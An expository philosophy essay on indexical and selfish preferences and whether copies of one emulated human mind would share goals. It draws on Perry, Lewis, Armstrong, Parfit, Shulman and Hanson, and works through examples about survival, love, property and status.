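# Indexical and Selfish Preferences as an Obstacle to Shared Goals Among Copies of One Person

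## Copied minds and the question of shared goals

If a human mind could run as software, someone could copy it, and the copies would begin with the same memories and values. They could still want different things, because many human values refer to the person who holds them (my survival, my marriage, my standing among colleagues), and after copying, "my" refers to a different person for each copy. Philosophers call words like "my" indexicals, and a preference that refers to its holder through such a word is an indexical preference. Whether copies of one person would work together or get in each other's way depends a good deal on how many of her preferences are indexical.

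Suppose a woman called Ruth wants to live as long as she can and also wants malaria eradicated. Overnight, a machine makes two copies of her mind. In the morning, the owner of the computer that runs them offers either one extra year of running time for the first copy or three extra years for the second. Each copy wants the option that extends her own life. Neither has changed her mind since the night before, and both give the same reason: "I want to live." If the owner had instead asked them which of two malaria programmes to fund, and they had the same evidence, they would have agreed.

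### Emulation and copying

A whole brain emulation is a software model of a particular human brain that thinks and acts as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a simulation, which only has to match the original's outputs. An emulation matches them by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model that has learned from somebody's diary. The model may catch the diarist's style and opinions, but if a reader asks about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory, or report that there is none.

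The same difference applies to goals. A diary model can write "I want to live" even if nothing inside it works the way that wish worked in the writer. A faithful emulation would carry over whatever in Ruth's brain made her want to live, including whatever directs that wish at the survival of whoever has it.

Nobody can yet copy a human brain, or even a mouse brain, onto a computer. Zanichelli and colleagues describe roundworm models that reproduce some of the animal's behaviours, and fruit fly models that recover known circuit dynamics. They add that no method has recorded single spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that the first human brain on a computer is a few decades away, and rules out the next few years. Stanford's planned "digital twin" of the human brain would not be a copy of any one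 person's brain, despite its name. It would learn from about 14,000 hours of imaging of roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

The question of shared goals requires only that the minds continue from the same mental state, which is what "copy" means here, and have their own experiences afterwards. It does not require deciding whether emulations are conscious, because a mind's choices show how it ranks outcomes.

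### What depends on shared goals

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. He expects such groups to have a large economic advantage, mostly because their copies can be deleted. An employer could save an emulation while she is rested and alert, then start a fresh copy from that saved state for each short job, delete it when the work is done and give the hardware to the next copy. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour or so. The employer could also have thousands or millions of copies train with different methods of study, then keep the best and delete the rest.

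All of this is much easier if the copies cooperate. Shulman writes that members of a superorganism would accept deletion, while self-concerned individuals would prefer to escape. In his political example, two powers can each destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's own inhabitants. Self-concerned inhabitants would therefore face a 90 percent chance of death from a first strike, whereas a superorganism could replace its members from saved states and treat the losses as ordinary turnover. Copies with the same willingness to be deleted could also staff a treaty inspectorate or a permanent police state, so whether superorganisms are possible matters even to people who don't think them desirable.

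In Shulman's account, copies of a saved emulation would at first have the same motives, loyalties and dispositions. Experience may later change a copy's values, so the copies consent to be deleted before that can happen. But Ruth's copies disagree on the first morning, before their values have had time to change, so restoring both from the saved state would bring the disagreement back.

To be fair to Shulman, his definition asks for readiness to self-sacrifice, which is a good deal more than common origin. He also allows that quite different mixtures of values and beliefs could supply it. A soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times over, he suggests, provided that other copies remained to take up her projects. He adds that some people alive today seem to have suitable combinations. That leaves open what happens with everybody else, and with the parts of the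 soldier's own life that have nothing to do with her country. (Shulman also argues that a person who cares only about her own future copies would still want them to care about one another; Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about emulations since the 1990s, answered the paper at length in *Shulman On Superorgs*.)

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, is more cautious about "uploads", his word for emulations. He borrows Hanson's argument that copying will continue until each copy earns only enough to pay for its hardware. Each copy would then be poor, though the copies as a group would control a great deal of wealth. They would have to cooperate to use it, and Sotala warns that uploads might be no better at cooperating than present-day humans. In that case, copyability could even be a disadvantage.

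His reason for doubt goes back to Mancur Olson's 1965 work on collective action. Large groups of rational, selfish agents have trouble securing a good they all want if nobody can exclude those who did not help. The same problem would arise among 12,000 Ruths, Sotala's rough figure for how many copies one mind could make of itself by taking over computers the way malware does. All of them want a law that protects emulations from deletion. Each also wants her time for herself, and one copy's effort hardly changes the law's chances, so each has a reason to leave the campaign to the others. Their goals also differ, because each copy most prefers the world where the law passes and she herself did not have to work for it, which is a different world for each copy. Sotala reserves "perfect" cooperation for minds without any self-interest, and for uploads who find their own deletion acceptable so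 long as other copies survive.

### The same words and the same ranking

An indexical is an expression whose reference can change with the context of use. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, John and Mary both say "I am hungry"; he has said that John is hungry, and she has said that Mary is. Likewise, "today" refers to a different day when said tomorrow, and "here" refers to a different place when the speaker moves. The word "I" has one fixed meaning, roughly "whoever is speaking", so its reference depends on who says it. This differs from the ambiguity of "bank", which has several meanings. The philosopher David Kaplan called the fixed part of an indexical's meaning its character and the part that varies with context its content.

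Kaplan's terms "character" and "content" describe what happened to Ruth rather well. Copying her brain copies the character of her wish to live exactly, but the content cannot stay the same because there are now two speakers.

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong". They live in different places and back different countries, so they take opposite sides if those countries go to war. Armstrong distinguishes the pronoun form of their preference ("my country"), which is identical for both, from the referent form, which names the country and differs between them. The example shows that the common-sense claim that identical agents have identical preferences holds only if the preferences are read with their referents filled in.

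His paper is about a puzzle in which a woman, Sleeping Beauty, wakes without knowing which of two awakenings, or in one variant which of two copies, she is. What she should do turns out to depend on how she regards the other one. It is not obvious, he remarks, that the Monday copy would give up a chocolate so that the Tuesday copy could have three. He describes several idealised characters:

- A *non-indexical* Beauty serves one cause and treats everyone's welfare, her own included, as secondary. The cause may be paperclips or shareholder value; it makes no difference.
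- An *altruistic* Beauty counts everybody's welfare equally with her own. A *copy-altruistic* one does so only for her copies: she would rather have the chocolate bar than let Cinderella get it, but does not mind whether she or the other Beauty eats it.
- A *selfish* Beauty gives weight to her own welfare and none to that of others, including her copies.

Non-indexical and altruistic Beauties state their preferences in the same words as their copies and want the same outcomes. Selfish copies also use the same words, "everything to me!", but they disagree about which worlds are better because each wants the gain for herself.

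A pronoun does not always make a preference indexical, though. In "every young girl rode her bike", another of the encyclopedia's sentences, "her" does not shift with the speaker. Similarly, a wish that every woman should keep her own promises contains a possessive, but two copies who hold it still want the same world. The wording is at most a clue to whether copies share a goal. That depends on how each copy would rank the possible outcomes, and the ranking can be written down exactly.

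### When copies share a goal

Let w be a possible world, meaning everything that happens in it from beginning to end. A utility function assigns each world a number, with higher numbers for better worlds. A non-indexical goal is a function U(w), which depends only on the world. An indexical goal is a function U(w, i), which also depends on the holder, i. Both of Ruth's copies have the same function U(w, i), which is Armstrong's pronoun form. Filling in the holder gives the referent forms, U(w, 1) for the first copy and U(w, 2) for the second, which may rank the worlds differently.

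In the case of the extra years, let U(w, i) be the number of years that copy i gets. The first copy values the two options at 1 and 0, and the second values them at 0 and 3, so they rank the options in opposite orders. If Ruth had been copy-altruistic, U would be the total number of years for both copies. Each copy would then value the options at 1 and 3, and the first would prefer that the second get the three years.

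Self-interest cannot be expressed without an index. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, encountered this problem while trying to infer an agent's preferences from its physical structure. If the structure alone determines the utility function, and the function covers the whole history of the world, then identical structures have identical utility functions. None of them can care about its own happiness without caring in the same way about the happiness of all its duplicates. Oesterheld therefore adds the time at which the structure exists as an index. Ruth's copies need an index that specifies a person instead of a time, but it serves the same purpose.

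It is tempting to say that copies share a goal if they rank all worlds in the same order. That is not quite enough, because most choices are gambles. Suppose each copy cares only about her own years, values every year equally, and faces these worlds:

| World | Years for the first copy | Years for the second copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Both copies rank A first, B second and C last. Now the owner offers them a choice between B for certain and a fair coin toss between A and C. The toss would give either copy five years on average. The first copy prefers B, which would give her nine years, but the second would get only one year from B and prefers the toss, so they no longer agree.

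So copies share a goal only if U(w, i) ranks worlds, *and gambles over worlds*, identically for every copy i. The numbers themselves need not match. Doubling every value changes no preference, as Oesterheld notes, and neither does adding a constant; a proof in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) relies on this freedom to rescale each person's utilities so that two chosen outcomes sit at 1 and 0. For copies who judge gambles by their average value, the condition is that for any two copies i and j there are numbers a > 0 and b such that

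U(w, j) = a · U(w, i) + b for every world w.

The table fails this test because world C requires b = 0, world A then requires a = 1, and world B would require 1 = 9.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of AI theory, defines a related but stricter condition. Two agents "mirror rewards" if they receive identical rewards, calculated only from objective information they share. An agent counts as self-interested if its reward depends only on information inside its own body or hardware. If someone clones such an agent by mistake, neither the original nor the clone can perfectly control the other.

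The definition covers every world, including those nobody has offered the copies. If the owner offered only equal extensions, two completely selfish Ruths would vote together each time, and an onlooker could easily mistake them for a team. Conversely, copies who share a goal can still disagree about means. One may have read that a malaria vaccine failed its trial while the other has not, so they disagree about what to fund. Sharing what they know can settle that disagreement, but not the one over the extra years, because there both copies already know all there is to know.

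The formula also provides an order for working through the problem. The first step is to check, for each of Ruth's goals, whether changing i changes the ranking. The second is to decide what i stands for, since a copy might use "me" to mean this one running program or anyone who carries on Ruth's memories. Armstrong finds that two ways of defining a selfish agent already lead to different decisions. The third step is to measure how far apart U(w, 1) and U(w, 2) are over the worlds the copies could bring about, and the last is to ask how much of that gap reasoning or agreement could close.

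## How to tell whether a goal stays the same when its owner is copied

Anyone can check a goal for a reference to its holder with a pencil and paper. The procedure has three steps:

1. Write the goal out in full and mark every "I", "me", "my", "here" and "now".
2. Replace each marked word with what it picks out for the first copy and then, on a separate line, with what it picks out for the second.
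3. Compare how the two lines rank outcomes, and gambles over outcomes. If the rankings agree, the copies share the goal. If they differ, the goal has split.

Ruth's wish "that I live as long as possible" has one marked word, "I". The wish becomes "that the first copy live as long as possible" on one line and "that the second copy live as long as possible" on the other, which is why the copies disagreed about the computer owner's offer. Her wish for an end to malaria has no marked words, so its two lines are identical.

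A marked goal is not always split, so marking alone is not enough to classify it. Unlike Armstrong's two nationalists, two copies of one nationalist mean the same country by "my country" and would enlist together. In other cases the referents differ but the rankings still agree. A copy-altruistic Ruth wants as many years as possible for "me and my copy-sibling together" (a copy-sibling is a mind made from the same earlier person), and the two copies' lines differ only in the order of the referents. If she valued her copy-sibling's years at half the value of her own, the goal would be split, since each copy would rather have a given year herself than let the other have it.

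### Marks that the wording hides

Writing the goal out in full is probably the step where most mistakes happen, because people can want something for themselves without using the word "I".

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, until Perry realised that he himself was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he only stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

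Perry argues that no other expression for himself could replace the "I" in explaining why he stopped. "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess" explains his stopping only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings the "I" back. He adds a version with mirrors at the ends of the counter, in which he sees a man with a leaking sack, does not recognise himself, and thinks "he is making a mess". This is a true belief about John Perry, but it would make him push his cart faster instead of stopping.

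A goal can also be about the speaker without containing the word "I." Suppose Ruth says, "Ruth should get the extra years." The sentence has nothing to mark, but she may be using her name to mean "I," as de Gaulle did. One way to find out is to ask what she would want if she learned that she was not Ruth. If she would lose interest in Ruth's years, her goal was about herself, and we need to replace "Ruth" with "I" before marking the sentence. If she would keep working for Ruth, the name can stay.

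Perry explains the supermarket case by applying something like Kaplan's distinction between character and content to minds instead of words. He separates the state a believer is in from what she believes by being in it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same state, and each will look in her own cart. But they believe different things, because each believes that she herself is making a mess.

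Perry's examples concern belief. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, extends the point to desire, using an example of two gods who know which possible world they live in and so know every fact about it. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know something new without having learned another fact about the world. Lewis concludes that the god would be ascribing a property to himself, such as living on the tallest mountain. Lewis calls attitudes of this kind *de se*, Latin for "about oneself".

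Suppose the gods like their world so much that they want exactly that world and no other. Their preferences about worlds are then as specific as they can be, but each god may or may not care which god he is. If one also wanted to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have an additional desire, but not for any further fact about the world to be true.

Ruth's copies could be in nearly the same position. Suppose they wake in identical rooms, each with a notice describing the owner's offer of either one extra year for the first copy or three for the second. Neither knows which copy she is. If each thinks the two possibilities equally likely, the single year gives her half a year on average and the three years give her a year and a half, so both vote for the three years. Then each opens her door and finds a number on it, and the copy who reads "1" changes her vote. She has learned only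 which copy she is, because she already knew everything about the two copies and what each would get. Anyone who had compared their votes before the doors opened would have wrongly concluded that they shared a goal.

Lewis also offers an analogy that helps sort such wants. A saintly crusader wants to live in a world without avoidable misery, and a snob wants to live in a better part of town. Both want a good location, the crusader among possible worlds and the snob in ordinary space. Two copies in the same world either both have what the crusader wants or both lack it, because they share that world. But one copy can live in the better part of town while the other does not.

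### Does anything depend on the first person?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in their 2013 book, *The Inessential Indexical*, that philosophers have greatly overstated the importance of indexicals such as "I". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* quotes them as finding "no interesting or distinctive explanatory connections between indexicality and agency". If they are right, it may seem odd to build a test around such words.

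Part of their case is that Perry's supermarket story works just as well without an "I". Ninan (2019) repeats their version in *De Se Attitudes and Action*. A shopper is looking for Clark Kent to tell him that he is making a mess. The shopper keeps walking past Superman, and speaks to him only on realising that Superman is Clark Kent. Here too, the explanation of the shopper's behaviour fails if one name is swapped for the other. This is Frege's puzzle (after the logician Gottlob Frege), in which a person believes something about an object under one name but not under another. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Inessential Indexical*, the book treats Lewis's gods as another instance of the puzzle.

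The other part concerns action. In Cappelen and Dever's *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017), a gunman is about to shoot a man called François. François wants François to escape the bullet and believes that François will escape it by ducking under the table, so he ducks. Cappelen and Dever think this explanation is complete even though it doesn't include the thought "I am François". They had earlier sketched a model of how this could work, in which an agent has an inventory of actions he can perform. He acts when he notices that one of his intentions matches an item in the inventory, and an intention without a match leads to no action. François's inventory includes making François duck but not making anyone else duck, so he needs no first-person thought. Cappelen and Dever claim only that action could work this way, not that human action does.

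Suppose François's desire to duck a bullet can be stated without an indexical, and two copies are made of him. If "François" names one particular man, such as the original, both copies want that man to duck, so they share a goal. If each copy instead cares about his own survival, the first wants François 1 to escape the bullet and the second wants François 2 to escape it. If there is room for only one of them under the table, their wishes still conflict, even though neither contains an indexical.

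So the objection does not remove the conflict, which consists of two different rankings, whether or not a special kind of thought produced them. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, remarks that the owner of a self-driving car may expect it to put her safety above other people's. If two cars running the same software for this purpose were about to collide, they would favour different outcomes, and we need not assume that either car has first-person thoughts to explain this.

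The objection does threaten the claim that first-person attitudes are a distinct kind of attitude. Ninan defends a version of that claim with another of Perry's examples. Al and Betty are hiking when a bear starts to chase Al. Both know this, want the bear to leave, and believe that it will leave if Al rolls up in a ball. They agree on the facts and neither is confused about who anyone is, but only Al has reason to roll up in a ball.

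Ninan then tries to create the same problem using only names. Carl wants to visit Mark Twain's grave and believes it is in Elmira, so he heads there. Diane also wants to visit Twain's grave, but she heads for Poughkeepsie because she thinks it is there. She believes that Samuel Clemens's grave is in Elmira but does not know that Clemens was Twain. We can predict both journeys by specifying the name under which each of them thinks of the dead man. But Betty will not roll up in a ball, whatever name she uses for Al. Torre and Weber similarly argue in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles* that objective information alone can resolve a Frege puzzle but not a first-person one. Telling the Superman shopper that Superman is Clark Kent solves his problem, but neither of Lewis's gods could work out which one he is from any further fact about the world.

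The bear case also shows that an "I" in a belief threatens cooperation much less than an "I" in a goal. Al and Betty want the same thing even though they act differently (in Perry's telling, Betty runs for help). Perry in the supermarket wanted what any considerate shopper would have wanted, and only his belief about who was to blame changed. Copies working together against malaria will need many beliefs such as "I have the night shift" to help them divide the work. The test therefore requires marking only the goal.

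Two people can come into conflict because they have the same desire. On the view Ninan defends against the sceptic, Diane shares Carl's desire to visit Twain's grave by wanting to go there herself. If the last bus to Elmira has one free seat, that shared desire makes them competitors. In *What is special about indexical attitudes?*, Valente also holds that these attitudes are special because of what it takes to share them. Valente argues that nobody can explain what it is to share another person's indexical beliefs and desires without giving up some plausible thesis about attitudes in general.

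### The test on ordinary goals

**An impersonal cause.** The goal "that malaria disappear" has no mark, and the copies share it. The more usual wording, "I want to eradicate malaria", is less clear. The "I" only reports who has the wish, so it can be left alone, but "to eradicate" has an unspoken subject. The Notre Dame review discusses the same construction in "John expects to win the election", where some linguists hold that the unspoken subject must be John thinking of himself as himself. Cappelen and Dever deny this. Ruth can test her own goal by asking whether she would be just as pleased if a stranger eradicated malaria. If she would not, the goal contains a hidden "I", and she should write it in.

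The goal "that everybody fare as well as possible" includes both copies and gives neither a special place. Armstrong distinguishes altruists who add up everyone's welfare from altruists who average it. They can disagree about whether to create another person, who might add to the total while lowering the average. But two copies of one altruist would start with the same method, so they would rank the outcomes alike.

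When a person whose goal is "my pleasure" is copied, each copy's goal refers to her own pleasure. If only one of the two copies can have a pleasant afternoon, each would rather have it herself.

**My survival.** If "my" means this one running program, survival splits in the same way as pleasure, and each copy wants a different program to survive. This difference matters only when the two copies can't both keep running, but then it matters a great deal. If a copy writes the goal out, she might find that she only wanted someone with Ruth's memories to carry on, which is a different goal and one the other copy shares.

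**Proving a theorem.** Suppose Ruth has spent years on a theorem and is then copied. Her copies share the goal "that somebody prove it", but "that I prove it" becomes a different goal for each copy. The review of Cappelen and Dever's book helps explain why the second goal is so hard to share. The reviewer finds it strange to say that he could intend to perform the philosopher Saul Kripke's act of releasing Kripke's unpublished papers. He could only intend to do something that would cause Kripke to release them. Likewise, one copy can help another prove the theorem, but she would not thereby have proved it herself.

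Most mathematicians would probably admit to wanting both that a theorem be proved and that they be the one to prove it, and a mixture of the two wishes behaves differently from either alone. Suppose each copy assigns a value of 10 to the theorem being proved and a further 3 to proving it herself. The first copy has found a lemma, an intermediate result. If she keeps it, she has an even chance of finishing the proof and the other copy has none. If she hands it over, the other copy is certain to finish and she will not. Keeping the lemma is worth half of 13, or 6.5, and handing it over is worth 10, so she hands it over. A copy who cared only about proving the theorem herself would compare 1.5 with 0 and keep it. The copies with mixed goals still want different things, since each would most like to be the one who finishes, but in this case they act together anyway.

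Copies can differ in their moral goals as well as their selfish ones, because some moral theories give different people different aims. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called such theories agent-relative, and called a theory agent-neutral if it gives everybody the same aims. Thomas Nagel applied the same terms to reasons in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), where a reason is agent-relative if even its most general statement has to refer back to the person who has it.

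"Let there be fewer lies" is an agent-neutral goal, while "I must not lie" is agent-relative. Suppose the first copy could stop the second from telling five lies by telling one herself. If they want fewer lies, both prefer that the first copy lie. If each instead cares about not lying herself, the first copy refuses, because lying would raise her own count from none to one. The second would much rather the first copy lied, because that would lower her own count from five to none. Neither is being selfish, and either may have to give up a good deal to obey the rule.

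A rule can apply to everyone and still be agent-relative. "Each person must avoid lying herself" gives each copy a different aim, namely her own honesty. By contrast, both copies share the wish that every woman keep her own promises.

This result needs two qualifications. Both copies can obey the rule at once, so a shared moral code of this kind would seldom put them in conflict. Counting lies is also a rather crude model of a duty. Many people who think they must not lie would refuse to tell one lie today even to avoid telling five tomorrow, so their rule refers to the present moment as well as to themselves.

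### A goal about one fixed person

Consider the goal "that the woman born in Leeds on 3 May 1991 fare well", where the woman is Ruth. The goal contains no indexical words to mark and is the same on every copy's line, so the copies share it, though it may not benefit them. If Ruth's original body is still asleep upstairs, the goal is about her and not the two copies, which the machine made last night. Copies with only this goal would take extra running time if they could use it to help her, and would otherwise not care who got it. Sharing a goal therefore does not guarantee equal treatment, since Ruth and both copies could agree completely that one of them should have everything.

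If Ruth died during the scan, the description "the woman born in Leeds" may fit nobody, or someone might argue that it now fits both copies. Each copy might also be convinced that it fits her alone. Lewis discusses a madman, Heimson, who believes he is David Hume. Heimson's head may match Hume's in every respect relevant to the belief, yet Hume was right and Heimson is wrong. Two copies who each believed "I am the woman born in Leeds" would fight over resources just as selfish copies do, but they would be disagreeing about a fact. If a hospital record showed that the woman upstairs was the one born in Leeds, both would then work for her, whereas a selfish copy would still want the resources for herself.

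Ordinary self-interest probably doesn't depend on a fixed description of oneself. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, includes an agent with such a description built into its goal among three designs for selfish agents, but points out that people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. A commenter replies that a pointer would be enough, and compares it to a file offset, a number that tells a computer where in its storage some data begins. On a computer with different files, the same number would lead to different data. If the whole computer were copied, the number would lead each machine to its own data. Human self-concern seems much closer to a pointer than to a fixed description. If so, the goal will split when a person is copied, with each copy caring about itself. Goals about a fixed person are more familiar when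 that person is someone else, such as a parent or a friend.

### Goals tied to "now"

In another of Perry's examples, a professor wants to be on time for a department meeting and knows that it starts at noon. He sits still in his office until noon and then suddenly gets up. The only change is that he now believes "the meeting starts now". Lewis gives a matching example for desire. He is in the middle of graduate admissions and knows that next Wednesday evening he will sit by the fire and think "Thank goodness that's over!" He will be pleased that the chore is behind him, not that it ends on a Wednesday, since he knew that while he was still miserable. Lewis suggests attributing such attitudes to brief stages of a person, each with its own "now". So even a person who has never been copied can hold the same wish on two days and be content on only one of them.

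For copies who run at the same time, "now" picks out the same moment and does no harm by itself. "Let the war end now" is a shared goal, and if "let me rest now" splits, the "me" is responsible. ("Here" works in a similar way. Copies on one machine can share the wish "let there be no power cuts here", but copies in two cities may not.)

Copies can disagree even about malaria, which looked like the safest example of a shared goal, if they start at different times from one saved state. The employer in Shulman's account of emulation labour would start them this way. Suppose Ruth counts a life saved from malaria in the current year as worth two saved in any other year, and a fund can save 100 lives this year or 150 next year. A copy running this year values the options at 200 and 150 and wants the money spent now. A copy started next year values them at 100 and 300 and wishes the fund had waited.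 They disagree, though neither cares about herself, because "the current year" is an indexical too and refers to a different year for each copy. If Ruth had put a specific year in her goal before she was saved, the copies would have agreed.

In the table, "me" means one running copy.

| Goal | What it picks out for the first copy | What it picks out for the second copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
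| That malaria disappear | Malaria | Malaria | Shared |
| That my country win the war | The country both copies come from | The same country | Shared |
| That everybody fare well | Everybody, both copies included | The same people | Shared |
| As many years as possible for me and my copy-sibling, counted equally | Both copies | Both copies | Shared |
| My pleasure | The first copy's pleasure | The second copy's pleasure | Splits |
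| My survival | The first copy's survival | The second copy's survival | Splits; matters most when only one can continue |
| That somebody prove the theorem | Anybody's proof | Anybody's proof | Shared |
| That I prove the theorem | The first copy's proof | The second copy's proof | Splits |
| Let there be fewer lies | Everybody's lies | Everybody's lies | Shared |
| I must not lie | The first copy's lies | The second copy's lies | Splits, though both can obey |
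| That the woman born in Leeds on 3 May 1991 fare well | That woman | That woman | Shared, but may favour one person |
| That the fund save lives now, for copies running at the same time | The present year | The same year | Shared |
| That the fund save lives now, for copies running a year apart | This year | Next year | Splits |

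## Family, property and status: goals that both copies have but only one can satisfy

Ruth has a nine-year-old daughter, Maya. Both copies of Ruth mean Maya when they say "my daughter", so when each wants her daughter to thrive, they want the same thing. If Maya needed an operation, they would agree on the surgeon. But each copy also wants to raise Maya herself, and that wish is about the person raising the child as well as the child. Two copies can therefore mean the same child by "my daughter" and still have different goals.

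Parfit (1984) draws the same line for ordinary parents. He asks whether a father's aim should be that his child is not harmed, or that he himself saves his child from harm. Parfit prefers the first aim, because a father would be wrong to insist on attempting the rescue himself if a bystander had a better chance of succeeding. But he thinks parental care may be more than a means, and that perhaps a child should receive some benefits only from the parent. Copies of one parent would share the aim that the child is not harmed, but would conflict if each wanted to be the one who saves the child.

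A split goal causes trouble when the good is rival, meaning that one copy can have it only if the other goes without. It causes no trouble when both copies can have what they want, as when each wants to avoid lying. Money and free evenings are rival because each pound or hour can go to only one copy, but the copies can divide the total. They cannot divide the position of being Maya's only mother, which at most one of them can hold.

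### Three parts of loving someone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Love* distinguishes love of particular persons from love of chocolate or skiing. If Ruth drops a chocolate bar, another will do, but her love for her husband, Daniel, is for him in particular. That love includes at least three wishes that she never had to tell apart before she was copied.

She wants Daniel to be well and happy. The copies share this wish, and it gives neither a reason to care which of them looks after him.

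She also wants his company. Each copy wants the hours for herself, though they can divide his week and enjoy some of his company together at dinner. Parfit imagines a man who divides into two people, and assumes that the woman the man loves will love them both. But she could not give both the undivided attention that she and the man had given each other.

Ruth wants to be the one Daniel loves. Both copies might satisfy this wish if it means only that he loves her, but at most one can if it means that he loves her and nobody else. In a harsher case from Parfit, both resulting people want to elope with the same person, who will take only one companion. They have to compete, and the loser may grudgingly do the duty that both had hoped to escape.

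Suppose a copy learns that Daniel will spend his life with the other copy and be just as happy as he would have been with her. Her wish for his happiness is then fully satisfied, so any hurt she still feels comes from her other two wishes.

Parfit's story of a dying man separates the wish that one's family be cared for from the wish to be with them oneself. The man talks by videophone to his Replica on Mars, who promises to take over his life. David Velleman's *Persons in Prospect* quotes the man as saying of the Replica, "He loves my wife, and together they will care for my children." The Replica will also finish the man's book, but the man himself will no longer be with his family.

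### Could each copy have her own Daniel?

The copies would not need to compete for Daniel if a duplicate of him would satisfy them. In a blog post called *Help Me Imagine*, Robin Hanson asks readers to picture a close community duplicated a hundred times, with all its spouses, jobs and homes. In his book *The Age of Em*, he predicts that emulations will usually be copied in whole teams. If he is right, many copies would have a duplicate of their partner from the start.

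Whether the copies would be content depends on what they love. In *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, Grau discusses a wealthy family who paid for a $2.3 million project to clone their dog, Missy. They accepted that the clone would not be Missy, but hoped to go on loving in the new dog what they had loved in her. In another essay, Grau argues that love has a historical dimension and that an account of love has to include the irreplaceability of the beloved. He builds on Robert Kraut's 1986 paper "Love De Re". "De re" means roughly "about the thing itself", as opposed to whatever fits a description.

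Missy's clone is a weak test for emulations, though, because it would have had Missy's genes but none of her memories. A duplicate of Daniel would remember the wedding, and Parfit thinks this is enough for love to carry over to a duplicate. He imagines falling in love with Mary Smith, who lives in a community where people regularly use a machine that replaces them with replicas, and claims that he would, and should, love her replica. But in his example the earlier Mary Smith no longer exists. If the original Daniel were still living in the house, both copies might prefer him to his duplicate, and the copies would be rivals again.

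Duplicate couples might also affect one another's relationships. In Hanson's example, you stay late at a party and your spouse doesn't mind until he hears that most of his copies are angry with yours for doing the same. Or a few of your copies run away, and every copy of your spouse starts to worry.

Daniel has wishes of his own, and they limit what the copies can arrange. On the first morning, his history with Ruth gives him no reason to prefer either copy, since both remember all of it. After a month it may, because he will have spent that month with one of them. The copies could agree to spend alternate weeks with him, but he could refuse. They could draw lots, but the result would not make him love the winner, and a copy who wants Daniel to choose her would hardly be satisfied by winning a draw. If he does choose, the copy he turns down still wants him to be happy, which gives her a reason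 to accept his choice. The strength of that reason depends on how much of her love was a wish for his happiness.

### House, job and name

Each copy also remembers owning the same house, holding the same university post and having the same legal name. Ulrich, in *Would an Upload Be Me, or Just a Copy*, asks "Who is married to your wife?" and suggests it might be all the copies equally, or only the one who is physically continuous with the original. For property, he considers giving each copy an equal share, and notes that the shares shrink with every further copy. A house worth £300,000 would give two Ruths £150,000 each, but twelve Ruths only £25,000 each. *Copy Rights*, from the science-fiction encyclopedia Orion's Arm, imagines a jurisdiction where a person and her copy form a kind of corporation, with an equal say over what they own. They could then make decisions about the house together,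 but they would still have only one house between them.

Debts raise the same problem in reverse, since each copy would want the other to inherit them. Psychologist John Protzko led a study of whether obligations such as debts follow a person's mind or her body when the two separate. According to UC Santa Barbara, the answer depends on whom you ask.

Both copies can answer to "Ruth", but a passport is useful only if it identifies one person. If two people use the same one, a bank cannot tell which of them emptied the account. The government could issue another passport, but the reputation Ruth built under her old name would be much harder to duplicate.

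### When one copy rises and the other falls

Some goods stay scarce no matter how rich everyone becomes. The economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods in 1976, without quite defining the term. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Nobody can make more paintings by the Old Masters. A status symbol stops conferring status once everyone has it, and an undiscovered beach is spoiled when enough people find it. Hirsch also included leadership, which he thought was less enjoyable when shared.

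Robert Frank, another economist, calls a good positional if its value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. The two definitions overlap, but some goods fit only one. Access to the seashore is positional in Hirsch's sense even if nobody compares beaches. Headphones may be positional in Frank's sense because a pair sounds worse after its owner has tried a better one, even though factories can make as many as people want.

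Copying affects both sorts of good. If Ruth was head of her department, two people who are used to being head now have one headship between them. If she was also its best number theorist, she now has an equal, though neither copy has become any worse at number theory. If one copy then becomes better than the other, the other drops to second place. The Statistics Norway paper *Are there social limits to growth?* makes the general point that status is relative, so average status cannot rise.

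Tyssedal adds that "zero-sum" only roughly describes such contests. A nearly fixed supply may still grow a little, as when the university creates another chair. The contest can also leave everyone worse off. Hirsch described one way this happens as a lengthening obstacle course, in which candidates need ever more education for the same jobs. If both copies spend a year on a management course to improve their chances of the headship, their chances are still equal and each has lost a year.

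Copies would have less to fight over if they cared about the status of their group. In the abstract of his chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), Hanson predicts that emulations will base their identity less on individual personality and ability, which their copies share, and more on belonging to a particular team. He also expects clans of copies to show off their common abilities together. For example, every copy of Ruth could want the Ruths to be known as the best number theorists, though this goal would make them rivals of other clans. Hanson bases his forecasts on social theory and projected trends.

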